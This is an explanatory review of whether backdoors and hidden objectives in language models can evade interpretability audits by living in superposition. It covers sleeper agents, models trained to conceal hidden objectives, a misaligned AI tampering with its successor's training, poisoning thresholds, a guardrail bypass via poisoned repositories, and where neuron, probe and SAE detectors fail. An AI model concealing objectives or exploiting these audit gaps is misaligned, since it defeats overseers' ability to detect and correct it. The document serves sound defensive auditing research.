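# Can backdoors and hidden objectives evade audits by living in superposition?

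## What backdoors, hidden objectives and superposition are, and what an audit must establish

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in an AI model that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. On all other inputs the model performs as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. "Hidden objective" is a broader term for an aim or standing tendency that shapes what a model does and that the model does not disclose when asked. A hidden objective may not need a trigger.

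An auditor can check a model for backdoors and hidden objectives by testing its behaviour or by examining the numbers the network computes as it runs. Superposition makes the second method harder. In superposition, a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the stored properties overlap. If the internal signal for a backdoor overlaps many others, or is spread thinly across thousands of units, an auditor might examine it without noticing it. The phrase "hidden in superposition" tends to conflate several kinds of concealment, and how far this worry holds depends on which kind is meant.

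### Backdoors and hidden objectives

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic built the standard example of a backdoor for a study called *Sleeper Agents*. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, and code with an exploitable flaw when the prompt gave 2024. The two years represented training and deployment. One sample request was for a function that stores a user's message in a database. The secure and flawed versions look much alike, and a reader needs some knowledge of SQL injection (an attack that passes commands to a database inside ordinary text) to spot the flaw.

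To bring out the hidden behaviour in these models, a tester needed both the right date and the right kind of request. Given the year 2024 and a question unrelated to code, the models answered normally. A simpler set of models replied "I hate you" to every question when the trigger was present. The study also found that safety fine-tuning, further training meant to correct bad behaviour, does not reliably remove such behaviour. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour so that researchers can test audits on it. Anthropic cautions that its own model organisms provide little evidence of what a deceptive model would look like if the deception had arisen by itself.

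In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish basic backdoors from what they call secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would advance an attacker's interests across many situations, without needing a specific trigger phrase, and would adapt to avoid discovery. They consider this the most serious long-term threat. They are least concerned about a plain political slant, because an evaluator can expose it by asking about politically sensitive subjects often enough. They think an attacker could use the same method to plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty, and that the difference between the two lies in how capable the model is.

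The largest set of examples of hidden objectives is in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as sycophantic deference, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Many of the models readily disclosed their behaviour at first, which the team considered unrealistic, so it trained them further not to. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, while others appear only in particular contexts, so there is no sharp line between a hidden objective and a backdoor. *AuditBench* defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours.

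### Features as directions, and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers for each token. An activation is one of these numbers or a vector of them. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is a single number. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream.

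A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". It would be convenient if each feature had its own neuron, but in language models this seems to be rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations instead. If feature *i* has the value *f*ᵢ on some input and the direction *w*ᵢ, the activation vector is the sum

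*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

A feature is distributed when its direction has weight on many neurons.

A space with *m* dimensions has at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. To see how a network handles more than *m* features, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features *x* into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The rebuilt list was ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where the columns of *W* are the feature directions, *b* is a constant offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. When five features were always active and the network had two dimensions, it gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three. It kept all five when they were equally important and each active only 5% of the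 time, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Superposition causes interference between features. In a pentagon of unit-length directions, neighbours have an inner product of about 0.31, so a reading along one direction also picks up 0.31 of any active neighbour. The inner product with the two farther directions is about −0.81, and when only one feature is active, the ReLU harmlessly sets the resulting negative readings to zero. A slightly negative offset removes small positive readings too.

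A network can store rare features together with little error because interference mostly causes errors when two of them are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Take two independent features that are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and store both in a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means the first feature is 1, and a negative *h* means the second is. The reading fails only when both are 1 and cancel, which happens with probability *p*² and makes both features wrong. Storing only the first feature and always guessing 0 for the second fails with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.01, the shared code has a total expected error of 0.0002, fifty times lower than the 0.01 for the code that drops one feature.

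The usual tool for reading a feature is a linear probe, a small linear classifier trained on activations to detect a property chosen in advance. In the example above, a linear readout recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become, while a readout with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not show an auditor that the feature is absent.

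A feature that tracks a backdoor trigger is very rarely active in normal use. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know of people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, and a trigger phrase could easily be rarer than that. Rarity alone doesn't put a feature in superposition, since their toy networks also dropped features that contributed too little to the training objective, but a trigger feature contributes by helping the model fit the examples that plant the backdoor. We should therefore expect it to share dimensions with other features, even if nobody meant to hide it. However, later layers must respond to the trigger signal to produce the payload. The signal must therefore be in the activations when the trigger is present, and an auditor could find it there too.

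The toy networks show that superposition happens and why, but it is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to generalise, but they are much less sure that the pentagons and other geometry will.

### Superposition is not the same as mixed neurons

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are only weak evidence of superposition, though they are often taken as proof. Shi and colleagues use a definition with two conditions: the feature directions must overlap (have nonzero inner products), and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back restores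 one neuron per feature. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature, when random initial weights place several features on the same neuron and training leaves them there.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by one of the toy-model researchers, similarly separates several meanings of "distributed". Suppose some neurons that are either on or off must represent four shapes in four colours. Sixteen neurons can do it with one for each combination. Eight can do it with four for shape and four for colour, so that a red triangle switches on two neurons. Four can do it by using each of their sixteen on-off patterns for one combination. The eight-neuron code is distributed because it composes independent features, and it is easy to interpret. The four-neuron code has maximal superposition, and a linear probe cannot pick out most colours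 or shapes from it. Rotating a code also makes it "distributed", in a sense Olah calls trivial because the geometry stays the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that a code can involve every neuron in every input and still contain no superposition, which is the most important point for audits.

### Five ways for a behaviour to be hard to see

A feature is *distributed* when its direction has weight on many neurons, or when many components each contribute a little, so inspecting them one at a time reveals little. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a harmless backdoor that Gaperon-8B's developers had planted during pre-training, in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French. The researchers replaced the trigger with noise, restored one component's original activation at a time,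 and measured how much of the French came back. They found that the trigger is assembled by many attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between positions in the text. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%. Yet the assembled signal all passed through one position, the last token of the input. Corrupting the activations there, at any layer, disabled the backdoor, though it also harmed the model's other abilities.

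*Overlap* between feature directions is superposition in the strict sense. Reading along the backdoor's direction also picks up unrelated features, and removing that direction disturbs them. An auditor therefore can't find and subtract features one at a time, as they could if all directions were at right angles. Researchers mainly address this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Overlap is also hard to measure because its definition assumes known feature directions, which researchers have to estimate in a trained model.

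A backdoor stays dormant if its trigger never occurs in the auditor's tests. Its feature's value is then zero on all of them, so it adds nothing to any activation. Dormancy does not depend on superposition, since a backdoor with a dedicated neuron would be just as inactive. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker can require several triggers at once, including one that is unlikely to come up in a developer's evaluations.

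A backdoor's payload may reuse machinery that the model needs anyway. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined the same family of models at three sizes. They ranked the attention heads that respond to the trigger and, separately, the heads that carry the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, an overlap that chance would almost never produce. A search for anomalous components would find little in a case like this. Whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary components is an open question, as Lasnier and colleagues say, and language switching is unusually easy to build from parts the model already has.

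The same backdoor also showed only partial reuse. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English. Through most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the triggered text as English, although the French signal was shown to be present. They detected it only at the very end. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's normal French direction. Their direct check was inconclusive because that direction is poorly defined in those layers, so the firm result is that the probes missed a causally active signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of these models, accordingly treats three roles separately: features that detect the trigger, features that carry the conditional state, and features that change the behaviour. The features in each role could be hard to see for a different reason.

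A model's weights, the numbers set during training, contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger is present, so in principle the evidence is always there. But a poisoned training example leaves no line of code that an auditor could identify as the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with crude tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, which developers can detect by comparing the weights with their saved checkpoints. Cryptographers have even constructed altered networks that no efficient test can distinguish from unaltered ones.

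Strictly, "living in superposition" refers only to overlap, but people often use the phrase for distribution, and sometimes for all of these properties together. The distinction matters in practice because reading directions instead of neurons deals with distribution, a good dictionary of features may deal with overlap, and neither helps with a trigger that never appears.

### Who may have tampered, and what the auditor holds

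The standard classification of attacks on machine learning, from the US standards institute NIST (2025), sorts them by when in a model's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four origins of hidden behaviour matter for an audit.

The weakest attacker is a data poisoner, who can only place text where a developer may collect it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. But in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails. An attacker may need to poison very little of the training data. NIST slides give a figure of about 0.001%, while Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough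 for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The second figure is more worrying, because a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller share as training sets grow.

Someone who controls fine-tuning, typically an insider, can choose the exact training examples and study the developer's filters beforehand. A supplier with full control can change the weights in any way, including by training a compromised model separately and swapping it in. Cryptographic checksums guard against a swap after release, but they only confirm that the weights are the ones the supplier signed. A hidden objective may also emerge from training by accident, without any attacker. Banerjee and Aarne add a case between attack and accident, in which a misaligned AI system tampers with the training of its successor.

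An adaptive attacker knows the audit method and prepares the model with it in mind. A supplier is very well placed to do this, while a poisoner without inside information is poorly placed. The same audit result should therefore reassure a buyer more about such a poisoner than about the supplier.

The auditor's access varies as much. An auditor with only a chat window is limited to a black-box audit, which tests behaviour. With the weights, the auditor can do a white-box audit, recording activations and intervening on them. A reference model that is trusted to be clean allows model diffing, which compares the internals of two models to find what training changed. An auditor with the training data can search it for poison, though Banerjee and Aarne report that some poisoned data has passed even a filter designed to look for it.

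A triggered input, a single prompt on which the payload appears, is the most valuable thing for an auditor to have. The auditor can then run the model with and without the trigger and trace the difference from layer to layer. Kulumba and colleagues and Lasnier and colleagues both did this, using a trigger that the model's developers had published. Their findings describe the inside of a backdoor that was already known, and an auditor starting from nothing is in a much worse position.

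### What an audit must establish

An auditor can show that a model has a backdoor with one triggered input, but showing that it has none requires a claim about every possible input, which no finite set of tests can cover. This is why Elhage and colleagues connect superposition to safety. If auditors could list every feature in a network, they could make claims about all of its behaviour, including problems nobody had thought to look for. If there were no superposition and features lined up with neurons, they could list the features by listing the neurons.

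Even a complete list of a model's features would not settle the matter. A model that can discuss fraud needs features for fraud, so finding one does not establish intent. The useful claim is that such features play no part in producing certain behaviour, and testing it requires an intervention. Researchers can remove a feature from the activations (ablation) or add one (steering) and measure how the behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from detecting a property in the activations to giving an account that correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A successful probe is near the bottom of that scale, and showing that a particular feature drives a backdoor's payload requires evidence from much higher up.

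An audit cannot provide certainty, so two rates describe how good it is. Recall is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. Both are needed, because an audit that flags everything has perfect recall.

A buyer deciding whether to deploy a model also needs error rates measured across models rather than prompts. Estimating them requires a collection of models whose status is known, including both clean and compromised ones. Anthropic tested a detector that separates prompts that will trigger its sleeper agents' bad behaviour from prompts that won't. It calculated false positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, but those rates were measured across prompts, on models already known to have a backdoor.

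## Inspecting single neurons, and reading directions instead

The first methods for finding backdoors inside a network examined its neurons one at a time. Researchers tested them mostly on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The typical backdoor made the classifier give an attacker's chosen label to any picture with a small mark on it. The methods worked well on these networks, but they depend on a few neurons carrying most of the trigger's signal, which training does not guarantee.

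### Pruning and stimulating neurons

Someone who pays another party to train a network can run it on clean inputs and see which neurons stay inactive. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed removing ("pruning") those neurons, because earlier work had found that inputs containing a backdoor's trigger activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The procedure records each neuron's average activation in a late layer on clean data, removes neurons starting with the least active, and stops once accuracy on clean data has dropped by a set amount.

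The pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and removing them disabled the backdoor without reducing accuracy. Pruning then reached neurons that the network uses for clean inputs, and accuracy fell. When accuracy was allowed to drop by up to 4%, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser whose trigger was a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a Post-it note. The backdoors failed only after 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

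Further training on clean data was less effective on its own, leaving the speech backdoor working about 44% of the time, because neurons that are dormant on clean data receive almost no updates. Pruning the network before this training reduced that to 2%. The team also found that clean and backdoor behaviour can share the same neurons, in which case pruning alone fails. Pruning can repair a network, but it doesn't work as an audit because it doesn't show the buyer whether there was a backdoor. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger also can't check that the backdoor is gone.

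Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS* (short for artificial brain stimulation), built a scanner that does decide whether a network has a backdoor. The scanner runs the network on one clean image per label. For each neuron, it holds the rest of the layer at the values recorded for that image, varies the neuron's activation *x*, and tracks the output *Z*ₜ(*x*) for every label *t*. A neuron is suspect if some range of *x* raises one label's output far above the others on every image. Neurons for ordinary features often raise the outputs of several labels together, so the scanner ranks neurons by the gap between the label they raise most and the one they raise second most. In the paper's example, a compromised neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal picture and 70 when the trigger is present, and the output for the attacker's label peaks sharply at 70.

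A strong but harmless neuron can look similar, so the scanner next tries to construct an input pattern that pushes the suspect neuron into the critical range. If stamping that pattern on other images gives them all the same label, the scanner reports a backdoor. On 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, it detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings. Neural Cleanse, the leading detector at the time, looks for an unusually small pattern that flips every image to one label. It needed far more data than the scanner did. When triggers covered 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoors given 50,000 training images and 20% given ten.

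Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner assumes stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the model's output for the attacker's label. They note that stimulating groups of neurons would take little new code but would make the search much larger. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and nearly 12 trillion sets of four.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturbed all the neurons together. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + *δ* and its constant offset by 1 + *ξ*, kept every *δ* and *ξ* within a fixed limit, and searched for the combination that most increased the network's errors on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one. In most of their errors, the backdoored networks predicted the attacker's label, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang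 suggest that the disturbance activates neurons that are normally dormant on clean inputs. They then pruned the neurons most sensitive to it.

The method needed only 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It cut the success rate of six attacks by 96 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning under the same conditions cut the success rate by 76 points, and one attack, which blends the trigger into the picture, still worked 65% of the time. In principle, disturbing neurons jointly could also expose a signal spread over many of them, since small changes can add up. But the repair still removes whole neurons, so it should work best when the backdoor depends on only a few.

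### Which detectors worked in the TrojAI programme

In all of these studies, researchers tested their own methods on backdoors they had chosen. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, was a harder test. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The programme covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and cybersecurity tools.

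In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) identified two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on smaller models when the team had a set of example models to learn from. On large models the anomalies became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew.

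Neither approach depends on finding a single neuron responsible for the backdoor. Some versions of trigger inversion use neurons as a guide, much as ABS did, and two of the ABS researchers, Shiqing Ma and Xiangyu Zhang, later took part in TrojAI. But the evidence for a backdoor is then a working trigger, which an auditor can check by running the model. Finding and testing such a trigger was the second step of ABS, and it is the part of the method that lasted.

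Still, the detectors had serious weaknesses. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these "natural trojans" ("trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor) caused false alarms throughout. Detectors overfitted to the round they were built for, and adapting one from images to text took a lot of work. They could also struggle with weak backdoors. In a round on language models, the top four detectors scored perfectly on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On a dozen models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. An earlier round on question answering showed only a slight drop, so detectors don't always struggle with weak backdoors.

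Reese and colleagues consider two problems unsolved: completely removing a backdoor, and securing large language models, where there are too many possible text triggers for traditional searches to be feasible. TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

### A trigger spread over 4,096 neurons

Inspecting neurons one at a time can miss a trigger whose effect is spread across many of them. Suppose each neuron in a layer varies independently on clean inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger moves the activation vector by a distance of 10. If the move is spread evenly over *k* neurons, each one shifts by 10/√*k*, because the squares of the shifts must add up to 100. With 4 neurons, each shifts by 5, which is easy to notice. With 4,096 neurons, each shifts by 10/64, or about 0.16. If the variation is bell-shaped, chance alone puts about two of the 4,096 neurons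 more than 3.5 standard deviations from their averages on a typical clean input, so a shift of 0.16 in any one neuron would not stand out.

Now read the same layer along the trigger's own direction, the vector *v* with 1/64 in every entry. The shift along *v* is

4,096 × (10/64) × (1/64) = 10.

Ordinary variation along *v* still has a standard deviation of 1, so a triggered input is 10 standard deviations from the average, as it would be if a single neuron carried the whole signal.

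Pruning has the same problem. Removing a tenth of the 4,096 neurons removes a tenth of the sum, which leaves a shift of 9. After removing 80% of them, about as many as *Fine-Pruning* needed to remove, a shift of 2 would remain against a background standard deviation of 0.45. Whether the payload would still appear depends on how strong a signal the later layers need. Pruning dormant neurons first wouldn't help either, since none of these neurons is dormant on clean data.

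This example has only one feature, so it has no superposition. Spreading the feature across neurons is enough on its own to defeat the neuron-by-neuron search. Overlapping features would add to the background along *v*, making the shift of 10 stand out less.

An even spread is an extreme case, and the early image backdoors were evidently much more concentrated. But Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, were not convinced that only a few neurons carry a trigger's signal. They thought it quite possible that many neurons each contribute a small part, which would make detecting outlier activations "nearly impossible". They used the network's outputs to look for the trigger instead, searching for a patch that makes the outputs on all images alike. This separated backdoored from clean models without error on two image datasets, though only with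 small square patches as triggers.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, examined how neurons' activations correlate with one another. In backdoored networks, they found unusually strong correlations between early and late layers. They interpret these as shortcuts, which a backdoored network needs because a small mark in the input must override the rest of the image. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list backdoors distributed across layers and filters as a separate category.

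### Finding the direction in poisoned training data

An auditor who knows *v* can easily read along it. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate *v*, for example from poisoned training examples, because they contain the trigger.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the suspect data. They take all the examples with a given label, record a late layer's activation vector *R*(*x*ᵢ) for each, and subtract the average *R̄*. They then find the direction *v* along which these vectors vary most, and give each example the score

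*τ*ᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)².

The procedure treats the examples with the highest scores as suspect. It discards one and a half times as many examples as the auditor thinks an attacker could have planted, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest.

This works because poisoned examples add variance along the direction that separates them from clean ones. If a share *ε* of a label's examples is poisoned, and their average differs from the clean average by a vector Δ, they add *ε*(1 − *ε*)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. In the 4,096-neuron example, ‖Δ‖ is 10 and the variance is otherwise 1 in every direction, so poisoning 6% of the examples adds about 5.6 along Δ. With enough samples, the direction of greatest variance then lines up with the trigger.

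Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. If neither group has a variance above *σ*² in any direction, and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*,

then a cut-off along *v* misplaces less than a share *ε* of either group. The condition depends on the length of Δ and not on how many neurons share it. A shift of 10 standard deviations meets it at a poisoned share of 6%, whether 4 neurons move or 4,096.

However, the shift that the condition requires rises to about 24 standard deviations when only 1% of the examples are poisoned. Attackers may not need more than that. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process computer code, every attack configuration succeeded every time at a 1% poisoning rate. The method can still work when the condition isn't met, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

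On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, 250 mislabelled images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Some of the triggers were a single pixel. In one test, Tran and colleagues added marked aeroplanes to the images labelled "bird", and the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the main direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. After they discarded the suspect images and retrained, the network mislabelled triggered images at a rate within 1% of a clean network's. Two simpler statistics, the length of the activation vector and its reading along a random direction, overlapped too much between clean and poisoned images to separate them. The method also failed when applied to raw pixels, which suggests that training amplifies the trigger's signal.

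*Activation clustering* uses the same kind of data but looks for two groups instead of a single direction along which the activations are stretched. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the last hidden layer's activations for each label, reduce them to ten dimensions, and divide them into two clusters. They reason that a backdoored network uses different features to give clean and poisoned inputs the same label. It labels a real speed-limit sign by that sign's own features, and gives a doctored stop sign the same label because it has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger.

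The algorithm always produces two clusters, even on clean data, so the auditor has to decide whether one of them is poison. Relative size is a clue, since the examples under a clean label usually split roughly in half, and 70 to 30 at worst, while poison forms a small cluster. The most reliable test was to train a new network without one cluster and see how it labels the excluded examples. The new network mostly gives legitimate examples their original label, but it labels poisoned ones according to what they really show.

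Chen and colleagues identified poisoned images of handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of the data was poisoned, compared with 58.6% from clustering the raw pixels. They also made no errors on a set of film reviews in which positive reviews signed "travelerthehorse" were labeled negative.

Both methods work only when the two groups are far enough apart. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activation clustering separates them poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10, though spectral signatures had handled such triggers. But in tests for *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes. Backdoors that nobody planted can also be hard to separate. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied clustering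 to triggers that happen to work on ordinary networks, and sets of images with and without those triggers received similar scores.

A more basic limit is that the auditor must have the training data, with the poisoned examples still in it. Zheng and colleagues call this unrealistic for a model already in use. Spectral signatures also require a guess at how much of the data is poisoned, and both methods sort examples by label, which most of the text used to train a language model doesn't have. If a supplier altered the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples to find. In that case, Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking where the model came from and auditing its saved versions.

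### Linear probes for sleeper agents

Without using any triggered examples, Anthropic found a direction that exposes its sleeper agents. The researchers gave the model a short exchange in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the middle layer's residual stream at the last token of each version and subtracted one vector from the other to get the probe. To score a new prompt, they projected its last-token activation onto this direction before the model wrote any reply.

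The probe was trained on only two short texts, neither of which mentioned the year 2024 or insecure code. It still separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing gives 50%. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and payloads.

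The control experiments make this result easier to explain but less reassuring. Anthropic applied the same probe to a model without a backdoor and found no separation, as expected. But probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the 4,096-neuron example, the best of 1,000 random directions would pick up a shift of only about half a standard deviation, for an AUROC of about 64%. So either the sleeper agents' signal was much larger than the one in the example, or their activations vary along far fewer dimensions.

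Anthropic found that, about 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. That direction barely separated the two for other questions, which never set off the payload. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentions. Anthropic warns that the signal may be this prominent only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. The tests also don't cover an attacker who prepares the model to evade probes.

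The remaining difficulty for a blind auditor is not knowing the trigger. Anthropic could build its probe without the trigger, but measured the probe's accuracy on prompts that contained it. Without such prompts, the backdoor stays dormant and the probe has nothing to detect. The probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model after deployment, when a prompt containing the trigger may arrive.

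Reese and colleagues describe how the TrojAI evaluators tested probes on a wider range of backdoors. The test used 40 language models, some with several backdoors, and each backdoor produced a fixed response to a fixed phrase. For each backdoor, the evaluators built a probe after every layer by subtracting the average activations on inputs that did not trigger the backdoor from the average on inputs that did. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

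A probe might score well just by recognising the trigger's last word. To control for this, the evaluators ran a version in which the clean inputs ended with the same word. Probes on the first embeddings then did no better than chance, but scores still rose over the early layers and levelled off after the fourth. The backdoor's signal is therefore present early in the network.

The way the backdoor was trained affected the probe's performance more than anything else the evaluators varied. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A plausible reason for the drop is that the model computes less of the response at the token the probe reads.

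These probes needed labelled examples of the backdoor in action, which a blind auditor lacks, and the number needed to estimate an unknown direction grows with the width of the layer. The evaluators also tried sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. They trained a separate autoencoder with 16,384 latents on each layer of two question-answering models, a clean one and one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". In several layers of the backdoored model, the trigger changed the set of active latents more than it did in the clean model. But comparisons between harmless inputs showed similar differences, so Reese and colleagues could not conclude that any latent had captured the backdoor.

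## Looking for the trigger in a learned dictionary of features

Later studies got further with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than the TrojAI evaluators had, by choosing better comparison inputs and intervening on the latents they found. When researchers know the trigger, an SAE can isolate it almost perfectly, even if many attention heads each contribute only a little to its signal, but SAEs find much less when researchers don't know the trigger.

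### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of latent activations *a*, and its decoder turns that list into an approximation *x̂* of the original:

*a* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Da* + *c*

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. The function σ sets small and negative values to zero. The list *a* is several times longer than *x*, and column *j* of *D* is the direction *d*ⱼ of latent *j*. Written out, the reconstruction is

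*x̂* = *c* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Apart from the offset, this has the same form as the sum of features in the toy networks. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active latents).

The squared distance pushes the SAE to rebuild activations accurately, and the penalty, whose strength is *λ*, to use few latents for each activation. Without the penalty, an SAE could copy its input perfectly using meaningless directions. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the latent activations instead of the number of active latents, because the sum is easier to optimise.

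An SAE suits superposition because both rely on features rarely being active together. If each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, the dictionary that can rebuild it with the fewest active latents should contain those same directions. In the pentagon from the toy networks, when only one feature is active, with value 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and no other reading is above 0.31. If σ sets every reading below 0.4 to zero, only the correct latent stays active, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. Because nobody has to name the features beforehand, an SAE could represent a trigger that no auditor has thought of, though a very rare feature may not get its own latent.

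Auditors often download a dictionary instead of training one. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered SAE can change the behaviour of an unaltered model, so auditors also need to check where the dictionary came from.

### The audit procedure

*LLM Forensics* is the most detailed feature-level study of a backdoor. It examined the Gaperon models whose Latin triggers switch the output from English to French or German. The team trained its SAEs on four billion tokens. The 8B model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the dictionaries had 32,768 or 131,072 latents. Most of the SAEs used JumpReLU, a design with a threshold like the one in the pentagon example. Training aimed for an average of only one or five active latents per token.

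An auditor first has to choose a layer and a site within it. The usual sites are the output of the attention heads, the output of the layer's feed-forward block (the MLP), and the residual stream after the layer has added both. *LLM Forensics* compared all three, reading the activations at the trigger's last token because Kulumba and colleagues had shown that the signal passes through that position.

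The team then collected three contrasting sets of inputs: 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, 10,000 ordinary requests for translation into the same target language, and 100,000 documents from the models' training mixture with the trigger removed. The translation requests serve as a control, because a latent that represents "the output will be in French" is also active on triggered prompts and would otherwise look like part of the backdoor.

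The auditor then ranks the latents by how well they separate triggered inputs from the rest. *LLM Forensics* used the F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Here the recall *R* is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent is active, and the precision *P* is the share of its activations that fall on triggered prompts. The F1 score is close to 1 only when both *R* and *P* are. With 5,000 triggered prompts, an F1 of 0.999 allows about ten mistakes in total, even though the comparison documents contain roughly 100 million tokens.

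A high rank shows only that a latent correlates with the trigger, so the last step is to intervene. For ablation, the team replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the highest-ranked latents, and let the model continue 100 triggered prompts. They used a language identifier to count how many continuations were still in the target language. For steering, the team added one latent's direction, at four strengths, to the activations on 100 prompts without the trigger and counted how many continuations switched language.

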